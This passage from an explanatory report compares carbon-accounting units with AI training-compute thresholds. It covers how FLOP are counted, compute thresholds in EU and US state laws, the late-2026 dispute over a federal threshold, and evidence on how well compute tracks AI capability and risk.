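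These budgets count only carbon dioxide in tonnes. They account for methane by the fraction of a degree of warming it causes, so nobody has to convert it into tonnes using a GWP. The link to temperature is therefore firm for a tonne of carbon dioxide but weaker for a tonne of CO2e made up of other gases.

Emissions are also hard to count. Forster and colleagues put the uncertainty at 8% either way for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, but at 70% for carbon dioxide from changes in land use, such as deforestation. For 2023, governments' own inventories of greenhouse gases add up to 45.7 billion tonnes of CO2e, compared with 56.3 billion by the IPCC's method. Most of the difference comes from forests. Extra carbon dioxide in the air makes trees grow faster, and governments count this growth as a reduction in their emissions on land they manage, while the IPCC's method treats it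 as natural. Subtracting the governments' totals from a scientific carbon budget would therefore overstate how much of the budget is left.

### Why the place of emission hardly matters

Winds spread carbon dioxide around a hemisphere within weeks and between the hemispheres in about a year. Much of it then stays in the air for centuries, so its concentration is nearly the same everywhere. A network of monitoring stations can measure the world average precisely. In 2025 it was 425.6 parts per million, give or take 0.4.

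This mixing makes carbon dioxide fungible. If a power station in Ohio emits one more tonne and a steelworks in Osaka emits one less, warming is unaffected. Sulphur dioxide from the same chimneys usually leaves the air within days, so shifting a tonne of those emissions from Osaka to Ohio also shifts the harm.

Tonnes of carbon are fungible even though they don't affect everyone equally. A tonne emitted in Ohio also warms Bangladesh, where farmers may suffer far more from it than people in Ohio do, but those farmers would suffer just as much from a tonne emitted in Osaka.

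### From warming to damage

The link between temperature and physical effects is weaker than the link between tonnes of carbon and temperature. The IPCC has high confidence that extreme heat will pass dangerous levels for farming and health more often as the planet warms. It is less sure about drought and rainfall in particular regions. If emissions are very high, it gives a likely sea level rise of 0.98 to 1.88 metres by 2150, but it cannot rule out 5 metres because scientists do not understand ice sheets well enough.

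The harm also depends on how many people live behind the wall, how rich they are and what they do to prepare. Economists try to put all of this into one number, the social cost of carbon. It is the money value of all the future harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide:

Social cost = Σ (damage in year t with the extra tonne − damage without it) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Σ is a sum over the years after the emission, and r is the discount rate, which makes later damage count for less. The United States government has published very different values for a tonne emitted in 2020.

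| US government estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | United States only | 7% | about 1 |
| First Trump administration | United States only | 3% | about 7 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | Worldwide | 3% | 51 |
| Biden administration, 2021 | Worldwide | 2.5% | 76 |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2023 | Worldwide | 2.5% | 120 |
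| Environmental Protection Agency, 2023 | Worldwide | 2% | 190 |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2023 | Worldwide | 1.5% | 340 |

Counting harm to foreigners, a choice that involves no climate science, raises the estimated damage per tonne of carbon dioxide from about $7 to $51 at a 3% discount rate. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the government working group that had produced the 2021 figures.

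The discount rate has a large effect because so much of the damage is far in the future. A million dollars of flood damage a hundred years from now counts as about $138,000 today at 2%, $52,000 at 3% and just over $1,000 at 7%. Economists disagree about how to choose the rate, and better climate data would not settle the question. Some take it from financial markets, since money spent on cutting emissions could have earned a return elsewhere. Others object that the victims of future floods have no say in today's markets, and that a person's suffering matters as much in 2125 as it does now.

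The step from $76 to $120 keeps the discount rate at 2.5% and mostly reflects newer models and evidence. An important part of these models is the damage function, which converts degrees of warming into lost income. In a well-known version by the economist William Nordhaus, the loss grows with the square of the warming, to about 2% of world income at 3°C and 8.5% at 6°C. Another economist, Martin Weitzman, proposed a function that gives a similar loss of about 3% at 3°C, but 50% at 6°C. Human-caused warming had reached only 1.37°C in 2025, so we can't yet tell from experience which function is more accurate.

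Even the effect of moderate warming is in dispute. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig, in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), compared economic growth with changes in global temperature, whereas most earlier studies used national temperatures. They estimated that 1°C of warming cuts world output by 12%, which implies a social cost of more than $1,000 a tonne.

Unlikely catastrophes widen the range further. The $51 estimate is an average over many runs of the models, and one run in twenty gave $152 or more. Weitzman argued that the average may be meaningless, because the expected damage has no upper limit if the chance of extreme warming shrinks more slowly than the damage grows. Nordhaus replied that this result depends on strong assumptions, such as that people would pay almost anything to remove a tiny risk of disaster. The IPCC doesn't put a price on such outcomes, but it says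 they become more likely as the planet warms.

### How strong a link does a unit need?

The top of the likely range for warming per tonne of carbon (the TCRE) is a little over twice the bottom. One country's official estimates of the damage from a tonne, made within about six years, differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Carbon markets work despite this because a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted, whether that damage is $7 or $190.

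The size of the damage matters when a government decides how tight to make a cap or how high to set a carbon tax. A factory chimney filter that costs $60 for each tonne it captures is a waste of money if a tonne does $7 of damage, but well worth buying if it does $190. Governments avoided having to settle on a figure by starting from a temperature limit, since they could decide to avoid 2°C of warming without knowing the exact price of the harm.

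Scientists can use tonnes of carbon dioxide to predict temperature, an intermediate quantity that they can measure and that governments agree is dangerous when it rises. They can't use tonnes to predict deaths or dollar losses, so requiring that of an AI unit asks too much. A unit of compute would meet the same standard as the tonne if regulators could agree on a measure of dangerous capability and estimate, to within a factor of about two, how much a given amount of compute adds to it. Each unit would also have to add about the same amount, whichever company used it.

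## How is training compute counted, and how do laws use the count?

Regulators need to know how much compute a developer used before they can estimate how much danger it adds. Developers calculate the figure either from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran.

### Counting from the model and its data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the computer first runs the model to predict what comes next. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. Adding these together gives a rule of thumb:

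Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If every parameter worked on every token, a model with 700 billion parameters would need 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on the same text, ten times as much as the 70-billion-parameter model. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters work on each token, and the rule applies only to those. If 40 billion of the 700 billion are active for each token, training takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little more than half of what the 70-billion-parameter model needs.

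The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing tokens with one another in long documents. Developers also sometimes have chips repeat calculations to save memory, so the chips can perform more operations than the rule predicts.

### Counting from the chips

The other method uses the hardware:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and 30% to 50% is common in large training runs. Suppose a developer runs ten thousand A100s, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, for 58 days at 40% utilisation:

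10,000 × (58 × 86,400) × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This matches the count for the 70-billion-parameter model. Utilisation greatly affects how long a run takes. At full speed, the same chips would finish this run in about 23 days.

A developer knows all these numbers and can check one method against the other. Outsiders usually have to guess some of them. If they know that a company ran ten thousand A100s for a hundred days but don't know the utilisation, the total could be anywhere from 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP (at 30%) to 1.35 × 10²⁵ (at 50%). The European Union's legal threshold of 10²⁵ falls inside that range. Companies often keep the size of their largest models and training datasets secret too. An outsider who can estimate each only to within a factor of two could be wrong about the compute by a factor of four.

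Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method matters little, because the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a twofold error equals only six months of growth. This is a reasonable argument for using a rough count to decide which models to inspect. It would not satisfy a company that had to buy a permit for every unit of compute, because a twofold overcount would double its bill.

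### Chips compared with coal

Governments can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without measuring the smoke. They multiply the fuel's weight by its carbon share, and then by 44/12, because a carbon dioxide molecule weighs 44 units and its carbon atom weighs 12. A station that burns a million tonnes of coal that is 70% carbon emits about 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

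Chip-hours are like the amount of coal a power station burns, and utilisation is like the coal's carbon content. A laboratory can test the coal, and mines, ports and customs offices keep their own records of how much the station bought. Such records help explain why Forster and colleagues can put the uncertainty in the world's fossil and industrial emissions at only 8%. Usually only the developer knows the utilisation of a training run, though a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how many there were and how long they ran.

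Secrecy causes most of this gap, so a law that gave auditors access to the developer's logs could close much of it. Agreeing on what to count is harder. Chemistry determines how much carbon dioxide a tonne of coal produces, but lawmakers have to decide which computing belongs to a model's training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge and varied dataset. They leave out trial runs and any later training.

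The preamble to the EU's AI Act uses a wider count, which includes pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) and the computing that produces artificial training data. If a developer uses 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and another 10²⁴ for the rest, the total exceeds the EU's threshold, although pre-training alone does not.

Heim and Koessler prefer the narrow count, which covers only pre-training. They argue that research linking compute to performance deals with pre-training, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model, so a count that included fine-tuning would need repeated updates. They also observe that fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, although fine-tuning and other later improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Since they wrote in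 2024, developers have begun to devote a lot of compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success, so the narrow count now leaves out more compute than it did then.

Even the wide count gives every operation the same weight regardless of its numerical precision, though many chips can perform about twice as many operations a second if they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16. The count also leaves out inference compute, which for a popular model can be many times the training compute.

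### The laws in December 2026

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the thresholds in Europe, California and New York. The table also includes the 2023 US federal order, which is no longer in force.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Test of company size | What a developer above the threshold must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
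| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year for the fullest duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | None | Notify the government, report security measures and the results of safety tests |

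The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across society. The legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials would struggle to apply that test to every new model, so they presume a model meets it once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, images or video. General-purpose models carry some lighter duties.

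California's threshold is ten times higher than Europe's, and its count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In March 2026, New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act, which uses California's threshold and revenue test. The revenue test exempts a university or small company from the fullest duties even if it trains a very large model.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. The law firm Mintz (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three use computing power to define which models they cover. Mintz contrasts them with an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, setting up voluntary federal reviews of advanced models. Officials use classified tests of what a model can do to decide whether the order covers it. A model could therefore fall under the state laws but not the federal scheme, or the other way round.

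The figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's order of October 2023, the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but state legislators had already begun to copy the figure. California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. That bill would have treated a covered model as a new one if it was fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, notes that SB 1047 would also have placed duties on the companies that supply computing power. The California and New York laws apply only to developers.

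None of these laws sets a compute budget, meaning a limit on the total compute that a company or country may use. A company could train ten models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, for a total of 9 × 10²⁵, without reaching the EU's threshold, while a company that trained a single model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to notify the Commission. Above the threshold, the EU applies the same list of duties to the provider of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP as to the provider of one trained with 2 × 10²⁵.

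The laws affect few developers. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10²⁵ FLOP in June 2025. Far fewer were above 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The case for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler's case depends largely on timing. A developer can estimate training compute from its plans, so a regulator can learn about a powerful model before training starts. Capability tests require a model that is at least partly trained, and nobody can count a model's users until the developer releases it.

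Heim and Koessler also argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade. A developer who wants to stay below the threshold has to use less compute, and with the same training methods that produces a weaker model, which is presumably less dangerous. Better training methods weaken this argument because they get more capability out of the same compute. They regard this as gradual technical progress rather than evasion, but a regulator would have to deal with the more capable model either way.

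Cloud companies can also confirm the figure, and large training runs cost too much for most academics and small firms, so a threshold rarely affects them. But compute is only a crude proxy for risk, so Heim and Koessler would use it in stages:

1. A developer whose model crosses the threshold notifies the regulator.
2. The developer tests what the model can do and assesses the risks.
3. The results determine which safeguards the model needs.

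A regulator could require some precautions based on compute alone, but Heim and Koessler would let the developer drop them if they proved unnecessary. They consider other metrics for the first stage, including direct estimates of risk, capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts the count for improvements in training methods. They accept that all three track risk better than raw compute, but find them too hard to measure early on. They also stress that most AI rules should not depend on compute.

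This is a strong case for using compute to decide which models to examine. Requiring some testing and paperwork for a harmless model is a tolerable mistake, but a dangerous model below the threshold may go unexamined, which could be much worse. This is a reason to set the threshold low. But every reduction brings in more companies, and American politicians and AI companies spent the autumn of 2026 arguing about how low the threshold should be.

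### The dispute over a federal threshold

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published a framework for regulating advanced AI in the United States. It proposed duties for companies that both develop models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported at the time that only a few companies met both conditions.

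Anthropic then circulated a draft bill in Congress, and the news site Politico published it on 16 October. The next day David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked the bill in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

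Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks said that leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Small developers would therefore have to pay for safeguards designed for much more capable systems, which large companies could afford more easily. If Sacks is right, a safety law could protect Anthropic from competition.

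Arithmetic supports him on the compute threshold alone. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 22 million hours of A100 time. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $45 million. A chip three times as fast at the same hourly price would cut that to $15 million, which a well-funded start-up can pay. Heim and Koessler foresaw that cheaper chips and better training methods would bring companies with fewer resources above any fixed threshold.

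The main reply is that Anthropic's framework has a second condition, so a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but earns $50 million a year and spends $200 million on research would have no duties under it. Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August by saying that the rules he favours often exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or spending (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*).

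That reply works only if the bill has the same exemption. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, as saying that the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the exemption is included, the bill would affect start-ups only if they grow large, which may be what Sacks meant by "eventually". His objection is much stronger if the exemption was left out.

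Other proposals in Congress also consider company size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would give larger developers more duties. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* covers a rival draft with two categories of regulated developer, one of which starts at $50 million, a tenth of Anthropic's revenue figure.

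Sacks and Anthropic also disagree about what the threshold is for. Sacks wants it to mark the frontier, which moves up as the leading models grow. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, they become a hundred times bigger in a little over three years, so any fixed number soon looks out of date. Anthropic says it based its threshold on the training that a potentially dangerous model requires. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP does not become safer because a competitor trains a bigger one, so Sacks's factor of a hundred shows that 10²⁵ is well behind the frontier but not that models near it are harmless. The framework warns that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, so on Anthropic's reasoning the threshold might have to come down even as the frontier moves up. The framework also suggests that lawmakers may eventually want a threshold based on capabilities,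 and recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that many AI safety advocates had a different objection to the draft. They thought it made it too hard for the government to stop a dangerous model, and it lacked standards for the auditors who would check developers' work. The government could block a model only after persuading a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft used FLOP to help decide which companies to supervise, but it used money and casualties to decide when a model could be blocked. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

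## How well does training compute track capability and danger?

When one developer trains two models with the same method, the one trained with more compute is nearly always more capable. Compute predicts capability much less reliably when the models come from different companies or different years. How much harm a model can do depends on additional factors that compute doesn't measure.

### Scaling laws

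During pre-training, developers judge a language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

Loss = −average of ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 60%, the loss would be 0.51. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

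Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, describe how researchers came to see compute as decisive. A team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, found that performance improves predictably as models and datasets grow. OpenAI researchers found a similar pattern for the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Later work on a family of models called Chinchilla showed how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws, and a simple one looks like this:

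Loss = floor + k ÷ C^α

C is training compute, and researchers find k and α by fitting the curve to a series of smaller runs. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. If α is 0.15, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining gap between the loss and the floor.

In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a start-up that works on coding models, used one method to train four models, each with roughly ten times as much compute as the one before, from about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP. On private code, the loss fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte, a unit that allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. Each increase in compute lowered the loss, but the last lowered it by less than the first.

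A developer can therefore forecast the loss of an expensive model from cheap ones. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. The forecast is a weaker guide to what the model will be able to do. Gupta and Reddie mention research on "emergent abilities", which appear in large models without clear signs in smaller ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

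### Better methods for the same compute

Each scaling law holds for one recipe, meaning one combination of model design, data and settings. A better recipe gives a lower loss at every level of compute. Magic compared its own recipe with those of several leading models with public parameters. The table shows how many times more compute each of those models used than Magic's recipe would need to reach the same loss.

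| Model | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 | 45 | 127 |
| Kimi K2 | 31 | 41 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47 | 35 | 15 |

A regulator who treated all FLOP as equal would charge the developer of DeepSeek V4 Pro for 48 times as much compute as Magic, even though the two companies' models predict code equally well. By contrast, a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, and the upper end of the likely range for that warming is a little over twice the lower end.

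The ratio also depends on the test. Nemotron 3 Ultra used 47 times as much compute as Magic's recipe needs for code, but 15 times as much as the recipe needs for mathematics. Methane's global warming potential similarly depends on the time horizon, but governments could choose one horizon and use the same published value for years. A standard ratio for training compute would be harder to set because companies keep their best recipes secret and change them every few months.

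Researchers call this kind of progress algorithmic efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of its yearly rate. The last column of this table shows what each rate would amount to if it held for three years.

| Estimate | Fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Compute needed three years later to match a 10²⁶ FLOP model |
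|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Halves every 8 months, or about 2.8-fold a year | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | About 3-fold a year | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | About 4-fold a year | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

All three results are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimates agree well, though Amodei calls his a guess, and Gundlach and colleagues infer efficiency from the falling price of using models.

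A newer experiment gives a lower rate for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of published model designs and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute about 44-fold over six years, or a little less than a doubling in efficiency each year.

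Patel and Han warn that large models may behave differently from small ones. Many design improvements mattered because they stopped large training runs from breaking down, which experiments with small models can't detect. Careful data selection may matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from poor text as well as good. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts saves a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but three-quarters at 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator correcting FLOP counts for better methods would therefore need a different correction for each size of model.

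### Seven times faster

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 14% a year afterwards.

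Under a fixed scaling law, steady growth in compute makes each year's improvement a little smaller than the last. A sudden speed-up in improvement means that OpenAI began to increase its compute much faster, found better methods, or did both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence that pre-training still improves models, and either explanation would support that conclusion.

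In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a less dramatic explanation of the speed-up. gw says OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pre-training, solved the problem around March 2026, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and made several larger runs in quick succession. If so, part of the speed-up came from a backlog, and we shouldn't expect it to continue at the same rate. Some of the improvement would also have come from extra compute, and a graph of loss against dates can't show how much.

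The measurements have weaknesses too. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation. Loss also seems to miss some important improvements. In the slow period before 2026, it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, the stages that follow pre-training.

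### Kinds of compute that count unequally

Epoch AI studied these later stages in 2025 with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of a model's training compute, so how lawmakers counted the rest made little difference. Developers have since added reasoning training, a form of post-training that relies heavily on reinforcement learning and teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers.

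The analysis compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on top of it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the score rose from 48% to 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, it rose from 50% to 95%. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the scores would barely have moved if OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pre-training.

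A regulator who added up the training FLOP would have seen two almost identical models. Some of the gain came from the extra compute o1-high spends on each answer, which a training count leaves out. Similarly, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a 2024 mathematics contest during reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

Loss doesn't capture these gains either. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and a later reasoning model, o3, had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reasoning training also helps with some tasks more than others. When Epoch AI looked for a general speed-up in AI progress, it found one in three of its four measures, at about the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure, which showed no speed-up, came from a test that gives models five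 attempts to write working code without outside tools. Companies may not have trained their models for that kind of task.

Other uses of compute often go uncounted:

- *Distillation.* A small "student" model learns to copy the outputs of a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Rules usually count only the student's training. If a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a student with 2 × 10²⁴, the student stays below the EU's threshold even though it has learned from a model well above it.
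- *Synthetic data.* Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text that GPT-4o had written, and producing this text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training budget. The EU counts such compute, but President Biden's order did not. Developers now also use models to filter data and to build whole practice environments, which are harder to fit into either rule.
- *Reward models.* During reinforcement learning, a separate model often scores the answers. OpenAI's researchers gave such models part of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the rules ignore the compute that goes into building them.
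- *Inference and tools.* A model can try a problem many times and pick the best answer, or use a web browser and run code. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts.
- *Research.* Developers run many experiments before they settle on a recipe. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling the compute for experiments would then speed up progress by 37%, without adding a single FLOP to the final training run.

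A fuller count could include most of these, but it would still add together things with very different effects. Nobody has worked out an equivalent of the GWP for converting a FLOP of reasoning training or distillation into FLOP of pre-training. Epoch AI doubts that anyone could do so with present knowledge, because the stages affect one another. Reasoning training, for instance, works well only if the pre-trained model is already strong.

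### Frontier models below 10²⁶

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He said that these included some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some took considerably less. His explanation, reported in the Chinese news outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), was that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

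Four days earlier, David Sacks had argued that leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP. Both claims could be true, because McCandlish said "most" and gave no figures for particular models. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that his statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. But McCandlish's statement shows that a model can reach the frontier without crossing the threshold that California and New York use. According to backslashN, McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes post-training, so Anthropic didn't get below 10²⁶ by leaving out reinforcement learning.

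McCandlish still calls compute an important foundation of AI research, and Anthropic might have built better models with ten times as much, so the disclosure doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. It also doesn't show how efficient Anthropic is compared with its rivals, because they haven't published matching figures. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do, and expects its proposed lower threshold of 10²⁵ to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

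McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of individual training runs. If AI systems do more of the work of improving algorithms, the compute needed for a given capability could fall faster than it has so far.

### From capability to danger

Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure danger, because some harmful uses need very little capability. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the American research institute RAND, estimated how much computing power someone would need to repeat a series of real disinformation, fraud and deepfake campaigns using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Consumer hardware would be enough for nearly all of the campaigns.

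Puri also cites an experiment in which a language model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. By the rule of thumb for counting compute, training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a sixteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In other studies Puri cites, people could identify fake images or voices made by much smaller models only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

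These abilities are spreading to ever smaller models. Puri analysed test results for more than 5,000 models that anyone can download, and found that the size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Developers may have tuned some models to do well on these tests, so the real change could be smaller. Puri also admits that nobody has fully proved models of this size could carry out all the campaigns.

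Some dangerous systems are not language models. Gupta and Reddie describe how the Ukrainian military runs models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on small processors in the field. Building such a system depends far more on suitable data and a clear purpose than on a large data centre.

Harmless tasks can also use large amounts of compute. Puri estimated the compute used for several ordinary tasks, including predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls and training product recommendation software. Each used more than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the fraud would also block these tasks.

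This evidence is mostly about fraud, disinformation and fake images, whereas lawmakers wrote the compute thresholds to address large-scale harm. Small models can write convincing scam emails, but that doesn't prove they could help cause a catastrophe. High capability probably matters much more for the worst harms than for fraud, and training compute tracks capability better than it tracks the risk of fraud. A common currency for risk would have to cover both kinds of harm, but a given number of FLOP doesn't indicate the same level of risk for each.

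Gupta and Reddie think the missing link between compute and harm also makes policy unstable. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that used training compute and chip performance to decide which AI exports to restrict. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the rule, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie argue that the government had never defined the misuse it wanted to prevent, so nobody could check whether withdrawing the rule would make misuse more likely.

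### Hooker's critique and the defenders' reply

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made an early and influential case against compute thresholds in 2024. As Ansari summarises it, Hooker argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always bring more risk. Hooker also objected that thresholds ignore what happens after training, when users can get better results from a model by giving it more computing time.

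Later evidence strongly supports the claim about stability. OpenAI released o1 in the year of Hooker's critique, and Magic's recipe differs too much from its rivals' for any fixed conversion from compute to capability to hold. Reasoning models have also confirmed the objection about compute used after training. The claim that more compute doesn't always bring more capability is true across developers and years, since a newer model can beat an older one that took far more compute. But within one recipe, Magic's loss fell with every increase in compute, and a developer who wants a stronger model still has good reason to buy more chips.

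Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. Epoch AI says that compute only has to identify which models deserve scrutiny, not predict exactly how capable they are. The most advanced capabilities will probably keep coming from the companies that spend the most on compute. A rough filter is good enough if it rarely misses models that deserve scrutiny, and lawmakers can add capability tests and monitoring after release to catch some of the ones it misses.

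Lawmakers can also move the threshold. If better pre-training were the only change, they could lower it regularly, perhaps by a factor of three each year. Epoch AI suspects that this won't be enough, because new kinds of training change which compute matters as well as how much. A threshold that counts compute from only part of training may eventually fail to identify the leading models.

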